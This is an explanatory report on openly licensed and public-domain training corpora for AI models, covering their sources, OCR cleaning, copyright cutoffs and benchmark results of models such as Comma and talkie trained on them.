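*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of two trillion tokens, about half English and 14% French. *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (Moody) reports a version of the collection with 2.267 trillion tokens and more material from Asia, Africa and Brazil. KL3M, another large corpus, consists almost entirely of US government documents.

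Other builders concentrate on one language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) combines 41 sources of German text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) followed in April 2026, adding 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained to larger amounts of English, German, Danish and code from existing collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

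| Corpus | Tokens | Languages | Main contents | Accepts share-alike licences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | Half English, then French and German | Old newspapers and books, government records | Yes |
| KL3M | 1.2 to 1.35 trillion | English | US government documents | No |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 523 billion | English, Dutch, German, Danish | Code, existing English collections, new Dutch text | No |
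| Common Pile, cleaned | About 460 billion | English | Patents, research papers, code | Yes |
| Institutional Books (Harvard) | 242 billion | Half English, about 250 in all | Books, mostly from 1820 to 1920 | Public domain only |
| German Commons | 155 billion | German | Old newspapers and books | Yes |

Token counts are only roughly comparable because models split text differently. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted 248 billion tokens in the text of Harvard's whole scanned collection with the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 311 billion with that of a Mistral model. The corpora also overlap. The German Commons took 70 billion of its tokens from Common Corpus, and the two largest collections both include American patents, court decisions and code from the same archives.

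Share-alike licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues exclude text under these licences because a trained model might legally count as an adaptation of its training text. That rules out Wikipedia, so they turned Wikidata, a database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had a language model rephrase them. Kandpal and colleagues keep Wikipedia but avoid model-written text, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

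The builders also differ in how strictly they check licences and quality. When Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter tests to the German part of Common Corpus, it shrank from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Nearly a tenth of Common Corpus comes from OpenAlex, the index of research papers that Kandpal and colleagues rejected as unreliable. Common Corpus's total of two trillion tokens therefore probably overstates how much of its text is both clearly free and good enough to use.

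### How much comes from expired copyright

The published sizes of the individual sources make it possible to sort the two largest general corpora by the reason their text is free.

| Type of text | Common Pile, cleaned | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Books and newspapers whose copyright has expired | 7% | 44% |
| Government and legal records, including patents | 43% | 20% |
| Open-access science | 19% | 14% |
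| Open-source code | 14% | 14% |
| Wikis, forums, web pages and other openly licensed text | 16% | 7% |

The first row includes some American works that lost protection early because nobody renewed it, as well as newspapers older than any copyright statute.

Much of the difference comes from newspapers. Common Corpus has at least 370 billion tokens of newspaper text, more than half from the Library of Congress's archive of American papers. The Common Pile has no newspaper archive. It also has few of the books that Google scanned. Its main book source is 137,000 American titles from before 1929, digitised by the Internet Archive. If its builders had added the Harvard books, works whose copyright has expired would have made up nearly 40% of the cleaned corpus instead of 7%.

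Historical newspapers and old books make up an even larger share of the German Commons, about 80%, because there is much less openly licensed science and code in German than in English. A change in the copyright term would therefore affect a German or Polish corpus more than an English one.

Most of the recent growth in freely usable text has come from licences and government publishing. The first version of Common Corpus, in March 2024, held 500 billion words, all from works whose copyright had expired, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*. By the 2025 paper, the corpus had more than doubled to 1,089 billion words, but its books and newspapers had reached only 550 billion. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that, excluding the old books and a few sources without reliable dates, about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020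 or later.

The builders also use less expired text than the law allows. Langlais and colleagues wanted material that was also safe to use in countries where copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so they generally accepted newspapers and works by unidentified authors only from before 1884. That cutoff allows 70 years for the author to live after publication and another 70 for the copyright. For several languages, they applied it to everything. Van Oort's team says that, as a result, the Dutch text in Common Corpus is mostly 140 years old. An American cutoff year would have added nearly half a century of Dutch books and papers.

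The 44% also does not measure what a different copyright term would change. The length of the term determines how far into the twentieth century freely usable text extends, but a newspaper from 1850 would be free under any term now in force, and so would most of the Harvard collection, which peaks between 1880 and 1910.

### Which genres depend on expiry

Developers can find recent research papers and program code under open licences, and government reports are often free to use from the start. Nearly all the freely usable novels, magazines, newspapers and non-fiction for general readers are old, because publishers sell these works and so rarely license them openly.

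Old books supply 137 gigabytes of the cleaned Common Pile corpus, while modern openly licensed books, which are academic monographs and textbooks, supply 16. None of the corpus's thirty sources specialises in modern fiction.

The contrast is greater for newspapers. Kandpal and colleagues found about twenty news outlets with suitable licences, including Global Voices and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. These outlets together provided a quarter of a gigabyte of text, or some 60 million tokens. The American newspapers in Common Corpus, which stop in 1963, contain 199 billion tokens, about three thousand times as many. In the German Commons, the volunteer site Wikinews is the only current news source and supplies about 10 million of the 73 billion news tokens.

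Developers have reason to want these genres. Langlais and colleagues cite a study of a million conversations with ChatGPT in which more than 30% of requests were for stories, role play, poems or other creative writing. Web pages contain little such writing. Old novels could help and are free to use, but they were written before 1931, so anything a model learns from them about dialogue or slang will be about a century out of date.

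Some gaps come from a lack of open licences rather than the length of copyright. The Common Pile is short of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, which people mostly publish online without an open licence. Copyright in web text has decades left to run, so until it expires, others can freely use the text only if the writers agree.

Few copyright holders have released their web pages under an open licence, and the pages they have released are hard to find. Van Oort and colleagues built a tool that searches the structure of a web page for Creative Commons licences and records where each one appears. They used it to collect 149 billion tokens, including duplicates, in eight languages from seven large web crawls. Some of those licences cover only part of a page, so for their own corpus they kept only the sites that passed much stricter filters.

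### Scanning errors, duplicates and missing dates

Most text whose copyright has expired reaches a corpus through OCR, software that converts page images into characters. On a worn page, it may read "h" as "b", run two newspaper columns together or treat a stain as punctuation. Volunteers at Project Gutenberg correct such errors by hand, but any larger collection needs automatic cleaning. Project Gutenberg has 79,646 books, and its cleaned English text in the Common Pile comes to only about five billion tokens, a fiftieth of the Harvard corpus.

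One method is to delete badly scanned documents. Kandpal and colleagues scored each document by how common its words are in a very large sample of English, and removed those with low scores. Bad scans score low because garbled words are rare. Cleaning reduced the material from the Biodiversity Heritage Library from 96 gigabytes to 35, although some of the removed text was in languages other than English.

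Langlais and colleagues try to repair the text instead. Their OCRonos model, which has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rejoins broken words and corrects likely misreadings. They say it seldom changes correct words. But it can rewrite passages on badly damaged pages, so the corpus may contain sentences that the author never wrote. Such changes may be tolerable for pretraining, but a historian would need to check the scan.

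A new edition of the Harvard books takes a more conservative approach. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, mark most problems and let users decide what to do about them. Their software works through each volume in this order:

1. It gives identical characters the same encoding. Scanning software may store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, which a computer treats as different spellings.
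2. It removes pages that someone scanned twice. It reduces each page to a 128-bit fingerprint and treats two pages as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in no more than six bits.
3. It separates title pages, contents lists and indexes from the main text, with 97% accuracy.
4. It rejoins words hyphenated across lines, using word statistics from up to 30 books in the same language.
5. It deletes page numbers and the headers and footers that repeat on every page.
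6. It divides the text into sentences and then into paragraphs on a single topic.
7. It finds paragraphs that recur anywhere in the collection and labels them without deleting them.
8. It records each paragraph's language and how predictable its text is.

In the last step, a small language model calculates the paragraph's bits per byte, which is the pretraining loss measured per byte of text instead of per token. A garbled paragraph gets a high score because it is hard to predict. A good scan of an unusual dialect may also get a high score, which is a reason to attach the score instead of removing the text.

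The labels on duplicates similarly let a developer drop repeated text while a literary scholar keeps it. Developers usually delete repeats because they waste computing time and make a model more likely to memorise the text. But in a library, the same poem may appear in ten anthologies, and deleting nine copies would leave nine of the books incomplete.

The new edition has 217 billion tokens, 10% fewer than the original. The builders designed most of the process to run within a month on one small machine, although computing the predictability scores takes months more. They did not run OCR again or correct individual misread letters, so many errors remain.

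About 60% of Harvard's scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, but another third has no usable publication date. Cataloguers sometimes wrote "18uu" for an unknown year in the nineteenth century, and for magazines they recorded the years of the whole run, not the year of each volume. Anyone who needs text from before a certain date must leave these volumes out or look for their dates elsewhere. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) took 97.7% of its training text from the Harvard books. Selecting English text from before 1913 and filtering it left 54 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the original collection.

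Rights labels can be incomplete too. Of the Internet Archive documents in *Wieszcz-XIX*, 93% have a public-domain statement from the library that provided the scan, but these contain only 84% of the text. *Wieszcz-XIX* includes the remaining documents with a flag showing that they have no such statement.

### How the commons compares with what models use

Large models train on far more text than this. Langlais and colleagues list recent models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Alibaba that used between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus is between a seventh and an eighteenth of the size of those training sets, and its works with expired copyright equal between 2% and 6% of it. All the corpora in the first table total less than seven trillion tokens, even with the full Common Pile included and overlapping text counted more than once.

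More freely usable text exists than anyone has collected. If HathiTrust's seven million public domain volumes are as long on average as Harvard's, they contain about 1.7 trillion tokens, seven times the Harvard corpus, though many of the volumes are duplicates or short government reports. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox", in which much open material is hard to find online, often because it sits in PDF files or library databases that web crawlers miss. When they checked the thousand largest sites in the FineWeb corpus, less than 2% of the pages overlapped with their own corpus. A developer who already has web-crawled text would therefore gain mostly new text from open collections.

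A source's size is also a poor guide to its value for training. Patents make up 36% of the cleaned Common Pile, but they use the same stock phrases over and over. When Kandpal and colleagues mixed their sources for training, they used only a quarter of the patents and repeated most of the research papers six times. Old books made up about 2% of the mixture. The resulting models matched some earlier models of the same size, but a model trained on 36 trillion tokens did much better.

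### Whether open corpora are enough

About two fifths of Common Corpus is still in copyright and is free to use only because its owners licensed it. The French start-up behind the corpus, Pleias, presented it as proof that developers can manage without copyrighted text in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024), which is wrong if taken literally. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that helped build the Common Pile, makes a more careful claim. She calls the idea that unlicensed text drives performance "unjustified", according to *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*, and expects models trained on open text to improve as the supply grows.

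The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, welcomes these corpora but worries about their political effect. Large technology companies have collected data for decades and can afford licences and lawsuits. If everyone else is limited to the public domain, the Initiative argues, open models will never catch up. It also worries that lawmakers might conclude that AI doesn't need protected works and strengthen copyright, a change they have rarely reversed. The Initiative would prefer a policy that makes books more widely available for training.

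The evidence on size supports the Open Source Initiative. Langlais and colleagues themselves say that Common Corpus is large enough only for small models. The Initiative's political prediction is more speculative, and it names no legislature that has reasoned this way. But the argument could well matter in court. A publisher could answer the Delhi High Court's concern about the burden of licensing by pointing out that a good free corpus already exists. Moody thinks publishers would be wise to fund such corpora because using them avoids copyright disputes.

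Companies are scanning books that may never reach any open corpus. *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (Ryan, Summers and Yu, 2026) discusses a shipment of rare books that ended up at an Amazon warehouse for AI training. *'Hoard and Destroy'?* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes campaigners who want a federal investigation and fear that a few rich companies will become "the sole holders of humanity's written works". That fear is overstated for any title that libraries also hold.

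## How well text models trained on freely usable text perform

A developer who wants to avoid copyright disputes can train on any freely usable text or, more strictly, only on works whose copyright has expired. Freely usable text includes recent work, such as a research paper published last month under an open licence. For an American developer in 2026, works whose copyright has expired are mostly those published before 1931. A model trained on openly licensed text can learn the programming language Python, which doesn't appear in any text from before 1931.

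A model learns the same thing from a sentence whether or not somebody owns it, so legal restrictions harm performance only by removing text from the training data. To isolate the effect of licences, researchers would need two corpora that match in age, subject, quality and size, while isolating the effect of age would require corpora that differ only in date. No experiment so far has done either perfectly, because old text also has more scanning errors and openly licensed text covers fewer subjects.

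### The same small model on seven corpora

Kandpal and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of licences. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on seven corpora, using 28 billion tokens for each, and tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for four of the sets and the average across all seven. ARC covers school science, and MMLU covers academic subjects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity, and PIQA tests whether it can choose the right way to do a practical task.

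| Training corpus | Freely usable? | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | No | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| Common Pile | Yes | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
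| KL3M | Yes | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Guessing | | about 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | about 29 |

(The published averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.)

FineWeb and OSCAR are both collections of web pages, but FineWeb's builders filtered theirs much more carefully. The models trained on them differ by three points, about as much as the FineWeb and Common Pile models do. Good filtering therefore helped about as much as unlicensed text in this experiment. The Common Pile model's improvement over guessing was about three quarters of the FineWeb model's.

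The model trained on the Common Pile fell behind the one trained on FineWeb mainly on everyday reasoning, scoring eight points lower on both HellaSwag and PIQA. The Common Pile has few of the blogs, tutorials and hobby sites that help with such questions. The two models matched on science and academic questions, but their tie on MMLU is limited evidence of equal ability because both scored only about four points above guessing.

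Models trained on Common Corpus scored lower than those trained on the Common Pile. Common Corpus contains far more old text, but this doesn't show that old text is worse, because only about half of Common Corpus is in English and all the questions are in English. Models trained on KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents, most of them modern, scored lowest of all. A narrow range of subjects can evidently lower scores as much as any other difference between these corpora.

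The Common Pile also includes collections of questions and answers that other researchers had written to train models, which might have given models trained on it an unfair advantage. When Kandpal and colleagues repeated the experiment without these collections, the average score fell by less than a point, with the clearest drop on HellaSwag.

### Comma and Llama

A model with 1.7 billion parameters is too small for most practical uses, so the team also trained two models with seven billion, both called Comma. They trained one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared these with other developers' models of about the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but not only on licensed text. These included Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They also included a model trained on far more text, Qwen3 8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in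 2025 and trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 1, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2, 2 trillion | Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag, everyday events | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA, practical tasks | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
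| HumanEval, programming | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP, programming | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 67.5 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Average without programming | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |

Comma's small lead over the two Llamas comes entirely from the programming tests. On the other nine tests, Llama 1 is ahead by one point and Llama 2 by 1.5. Comma's programming ability comes from code whose authors chose open licences, so copyright expiry did not contribute to its strongest results.

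Some individual scores are unstable. Comma's result on ARC-Challenge fell seven points when the team doubled the amount of training. Three versions of the trillion-token model, trained with slightly different settings, scored between 45.2 and 50.8 on the same questions. Part of Comma's eight-point lead over Llama 1 on that test may therefore be luck. Its weakness on HellaSwag is too large and consistent to be luck.

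These comparisons hold model size and the amount of training roughly constant, so they are fairly good evidence about the effect of licences. They are less controlled than the 1.7B experiment because each developer used its own training methods. Comma's developers also had two more years of published research than Meta had for Llama 1, which probably makes the open text look slightly better than it is. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model, from the same period as Llama 2, averaged 58.8, slightly above the larger Comma run.

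The comparison with Qwen3 8B doesn't separate the effect of licensing from the effect of the amount of text. The two are connected, because the cleaned Common Pile has about 460 billion tokens and a developer would have to go through it almost eighty times to match Qwen3's 36 trillion. Repetition brings diminishing returns, and the two-trillion-token Comma run already used some sources up to sixteen times. Kandpal and colleagues expect that a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better, but a different mixture of the same text seems unlikely to make up for an eighteenfold difference in training. Stella Biderman's view that unlicensed text isn't what drives performance holds up reasonably well for models on the scale of Llama 2, but nobody has tested it on a much larger model.

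### What old books added to Comma

The Common Pile is mostly modern text, so Comma's scores are weak evidence about works whose copyright has expired. The way Comma's builders chose its training mixture is better evidence. They trained a separate small model on each source that had enough text, ran the same kinds of test on it, and then drew more often on sources whose models scored well than on those whose models scored badly.

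The builders gave old books low priority in training. They used the Internet Archive's pre-1929 books once, and only a quarter of the text from the Library of Congress and the Biodiversity Heritage Library. They went through Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange six times. For the last 38 billion tokens of training, when developers usually switch to their best material, the builders left out old books. Modern open-access books supplied 16% of that final mixture.

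The ranking of sources depends on the tests. A Victorian novel contains little that would help a model with a science exam or a question about fixing a household appliance, and none of the tests involved writing a story. A developer who wanted a model to write good fiction might have ranked the sources differently.

Another experiment suggests that old books also do little harm. In one trillion-token run, the team trained the model on patents and old books for a long first stage and used the better sources at the end. By the published quantities, old books made up about 9% of this model's training text, compared with 2% in the standard mixture. Its average score was 53.5, compared with 53.8 for a run with the same settings and the standard mixture. Training on the better sources last may have made up for a poor start.

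### talkie and its modern twin

A vintage language model is trained only on text published before a chosen date. The largest with reported results is talkie, released in April 2026 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because that is where the US public domain currently ends.

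To find out how much the restriction reduced performance, they also trained a twin on FineWeb. The twin has the same design and size as talkie and used the same amount of computation, but its training text is modern, free of scanning errors and mostly in copyright.

talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and on working with numbers. It did clearly worse on questions of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that a person in 1930 could not have answered, the knowledge gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect that scanning errors and a different range of subjects explain the rest.

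The experiment therefore estimates the combined effect of age, subject matter and scanning quality, with licences changing at the same time. Removing the anachronistic questions eliminates the most obvious effect of age, that nobody in 1930 could write about later events, but not subtler ones. For example, the answer to a science question may have been known in 1930 but appeared in fewer books than it does today. The near parity on language is easier to interpret, because the model trained on old scans learned English grammar and simple arithmetic about as well as one trained on the web, despite all the scans' disadvantages.

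Programming is a harder test, since modern computers did not exist in 1930. The researchers showed vintage and modern models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The modern models did far better, as expected. The vintage models solved a few problems, and larger vintage models solved more. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, when given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to produce a function that reverses the shift.

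Levine and colleagues planned a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, for the summer of 2026. On 30 May 2026 the talkie project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only the original model, a version for conversation and the modern twin. The team preliminarily estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the one behind the first ChatGPT. That would be a considerable achievement with text nearly a century old or older, although the first ChatGPT dates from 2022.

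### How much scanning errors cost

Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 works to measure how much OCR errors impair learning. A model trained on ordinary OCR text had 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human-typed text. Simple automatic cleaning, which fixes or removes patterns typical of scanning errors, raised this to about 70%.

The percentages are averages over 63 tests. They presumably measure how much a model improves for a given amount of computation, though the description is brief. They can't refer to the share of correct answers, because 30% of a typical score would be lower than a model could get by guessing.

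This is one of the few results in which the age and copyright status of the works both stay fixed. Only the transcription changed, so the whole loss comes from digitisation. Most of that loss is reversible, because someone can transcribe an old book properly, whereas nobody can add information about antibiotics to a book from 1925. A shorter copyright term would release newer books, which are often more cleanly printed, but their text would still have to come from scans.

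Newer AI-based OCR systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old pages, which defeats the purpose of a vintage model. This would matter less to a developer who only wants more text, although invented sentences are a problem in any corpus. The team is building its own OCR system from historical material and plans to transcribe the whole collection again.

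An extract from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in talkie's training data shows how bad the text can be. The Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4", and stray symbols interrupt most lines. Volunteers have produced a clean copy of that book, but hardly anyone has retyped the millions of obscure books.

### Models with earlier cutoffs

*A Language Model from 1913* presents a smaller vintage model called TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters. Its developers had only 54 billion tokens of suitable text, so they went through it about two and a half times. *A Language Model from 1913* compares it with other vintage models and two modern ones:

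| Model | Text from | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
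| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Guessing would score about 25% on each test, so the three smallest vintage models learned almost nothing that ARC-Challenge measures. talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, but scores about the same on HellaSwag.

Most of talkie's large lead over TypewriterLM in the table probably comes from scale, since talkie is nearly twice as large and had almost five times as much distinct text. Its text also runs seventeen years later, but measuring what the books of 1914 to 1930 contribute would require training two models of the same size on equal amounts of text with different cutoffs.

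Comma and talkie can be roughly compared because both were trained on freely usable text, and the main difference is the age of that text. The trillion-token Comma scored 68.4 on ARC-Easy, 52.8 on ARC-Challenge and 62.6 on HellaSwag, 13 to 17 points higher than talkie on each test. Age accounts for only part of this gap, because Comma also used about twice as much computation and mostly clean digital text, and the two teams presented the questions differently. The gap still suggests that openly licensed and government text improves a model's general ability more than a large supply of works whose copyright has expired.

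The vintage models also struggle with the history of their own periods. TypewriterLM's developers collected 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines that one of Google's Gemini models could identify and date correctly, then asked each vintage model about those from before its cutoff. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some other correct information for 34.5% of the events it was asked about, compared with 6.2% for TypewriterLM. Wikipedia's editors choose events that seem important today, which may differ from those newspapers covered most at the time.

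All of the date limits let some later text through. Modern documents with wrong dates got into talkie's corpus, so it could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had some information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM's developers traced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. Such leaks are a serious problem for a historian who wants to know what people could have predicted in 1913, but they hardly affect the scores above, since no model correctly described more than 1% of the later events.

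### Old models and modern tests

Most of these tests use modern English, so a model may fail because the wording is unfamiliar even when the idea isn't. To separate these two causes, TypewriterLM's developers took the HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, rewrite them in the prose of the 1800s. Someone baking cookies, for example, might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. This left 2,048 questions.

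| Model | Timeless subjects, modern wording | Rewritten in period style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern subjects changed the scores very little. Changing the style lowered Qwen3-4B's score by twelve points and significantly raised the scores of two of the three vintage models, which reduced Qwen's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than two. Because the models stayed the same, this isolates the effect of style better than any comparison between corpora could. The rewriting may have made some questions harder or ambiguous, but that would not explain why two vintage models improved.

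The same reversal appears in Polish. *Wieszcz-XIX* tests how well a small model trained on pre-1918 text predicts particular words, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. On terms from the period, the old-text model scored 0.89, while two modern Polish models scored 1.39 and 1.50. On modern terms, the old-text model scored 3.95 and the modern models scored between 1.2 and 1.3. Because the old-text model did better on period terms, general weakness alone cannot explain its poor score on modern ones. The paper also tests fourteen words not used to filter the corpus, including the Polish for penicillin, radar and supermarket, and reports almost the same result.

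Outside researchers have been less impressed with talkie's writing about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models can represent earlier periods. Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored more than 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-gap questions when they had to write the answers themselves. talkie had trouble following even the simpler questions. It did better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given context, beating the other open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best system scored only 71.7% on that task.

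talkie was also only moderately good at imitating a particular decade, the skill one might most expect of it. *Chronologic* suggests that its training text leans towards the later years because publishers were issuing more books by then, so that its nineteenth-century prose sounds too recent. Training on a century of old text does not by itself teach a model to tell 1840 from 1920.

### Teaching an old model to answer questions

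Some of talkie's difficulty with instructions comes from the second stage of training. Developers usually teach a model to converse by training it on many thousands of example exchanges, and no such examples survive from 1930. Levine and colleagues made their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and trained it towards those that scored well, which raised the average grade from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. For a final round they used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

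This stage greatly affects how much of a model's knowledge a test can detect. Before it, talkie answered 2.9% of the questions about past events correctly, and afterwards 34.5%. The original model had evidently learned many of the facts but seldom produced them in reply to a question.

The use of a grading model complicates any claim that talkie depends only on public domain text. The grading model was trained on modern material, much of it in copyright, and some of its habits carry over to talkie. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website.

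The developers of TypewriterLM tried to keep modern influence out of its training answers by requiring every word to come from a pre-1913 source passage or a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". They made a set of about a thousand examples, for which Claude wrote the questions, and another of 287,860. A judging model preferred TypewriterLM's answers to those of GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons after training on the small set and 42% after training on the large one. GPT-1900 is less than half the size but was trained on answers that modern models wrote without this restriction. A strict vocabulary limit therefore seems to make a model's answers somewhat worse, but not drastically.

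### What copyrighted books add

All the comparisons so far change many things about the text at once. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, instead studied what models gain from particular books, the pirated ones in Books3. They assembled 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages, hid a proper name in each, and asked six commercial and open models to supply the name without showing them the book's title.

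The books that someone chooses to pirate may differ from others, so comparing the two halves directly could mislead. Jia and Nagaraj used the fact that Books3 covers some years much better than others. Nearly 14% of its titles appeared in 2013 and 2014 alone. For each publication year *t*, they calculated

Shareₜ = (Books3 titles first published in year *t*) ÷ (all Books3 titles)

and used this share to predict whether a book was in the collection. They then estimated how accuracy changed with the predicted probability. If the year of publication affects accuracy only through Books3, the result is the effect of having the book's full text.

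A book's inclusion in Books3 raised the share of names that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got right by 2.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 23% over its average of about 12%. The relative increase was 21% for GPT-4o and 7% to 9% for the larger Llama model, Claude and Gemini. The smallest Llama model showed no effect, although Meta is known to have trained Llama on Books3, so a small model may not retain such details. The effects were larger for less popular books. A model can learn the names in famous novels without the full text, from the many quotations and discussions on the web.

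The year of publication probably matters in other ways too. A model whose training data ended in 2021 can't have learned the names in a 2022 novel, whether or not Books3 included it. Newer books have also had less time to attract reviews, which Jia and Nagaraj partly address by adjusting for ratings on the book site Goodreads. They obtained the text of their sample from Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library. A developer that also downloaded books there could have trained on the comparison books, which would instead make the estimates too low.

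In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that Jia and Nagaraj took a test other researchers had designed to find out which books a model had memorised and relabelled it as a measure of performance. Guessing a hidden name is almost the same task as predicting the next word, so the test is unusually sensitive to whether the model has seen that exact passage. Sag thinks it shows "almost nothing" about whether a model can summarise, translate or reason.

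He is right about general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the measure narrow. Their result is more useful for questions about particular books. Someone who asks a model about an obscure novel from 2013 wants an answer that draws on the book, and the model has few other sources to learn about it from. That gives the owners of obscure books a stronger case for payment than the owners of famous ones. But a model trained without the novel wouldn't necessarily be any worse at its other tasks.

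An earlier Norwegian project, Mímir, tested that question more directly. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa and colleagues (2024) compared Norwegian models trained with and without works that publishers control. Books and newspapers together tended to improve results across varied tasks, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Standard tests seldom reward storytelling, which may explain the result for fiction. The models are now old, but the finding may still apply to smaller languages, which have less free text than English.

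Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance models lose when developers exclude websites whose owners ask AI companies not to copy their pages. They call this loss the data compliance gap. For models of 1.5 billion parameters and the requests in force in January 2025, the gap in general knowledge was close to zero, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. This is encouraging for a developer who relies on an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's Article 4. It does not show how well models trained only on freely usable text perform, because most of the remaining pages were still in copyright and their owners had not objected.

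## Free images and the models trained on them

Image generators have much less out-of-copyright material to learn from than text models do. Books and newspapers go back centuries, but most photographs ever taken date from the last twenty years. A picture that a 30-year-old posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2010 will stay in copyright through 2130 if the photographer lives to 80. Nearly all the modern photographs that developers can freely use are therefore available because the photographer chose to allow it.

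### How long pictures stay in copyright

The copyright status of old photographs is harder to check than that of old books, because a print often has no name or date on it and nothing to show whether anyone published it. In the United States, the length of copyright can depend on all three. A press photograph that a newspaper published in 1930 has been free since January 2026. An unpublished family snapshot taken the same day by an unknown photographer is under copyright for 120 years from its creation, through 2050.

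Many American photographs from the following decades lost protection early, as books did, because they lacked a copyright notice or a renewal. Proving this for a particular picture is slow, since a loose print doesn't show which magazine, if any, published it.

Each EU country decides how long to protect photographs that aren't original enough for the full copyright term of the photographer's life plus 70 years. Spain protects them for 25 years from when they were taken, and Germany for 50 years from publication.

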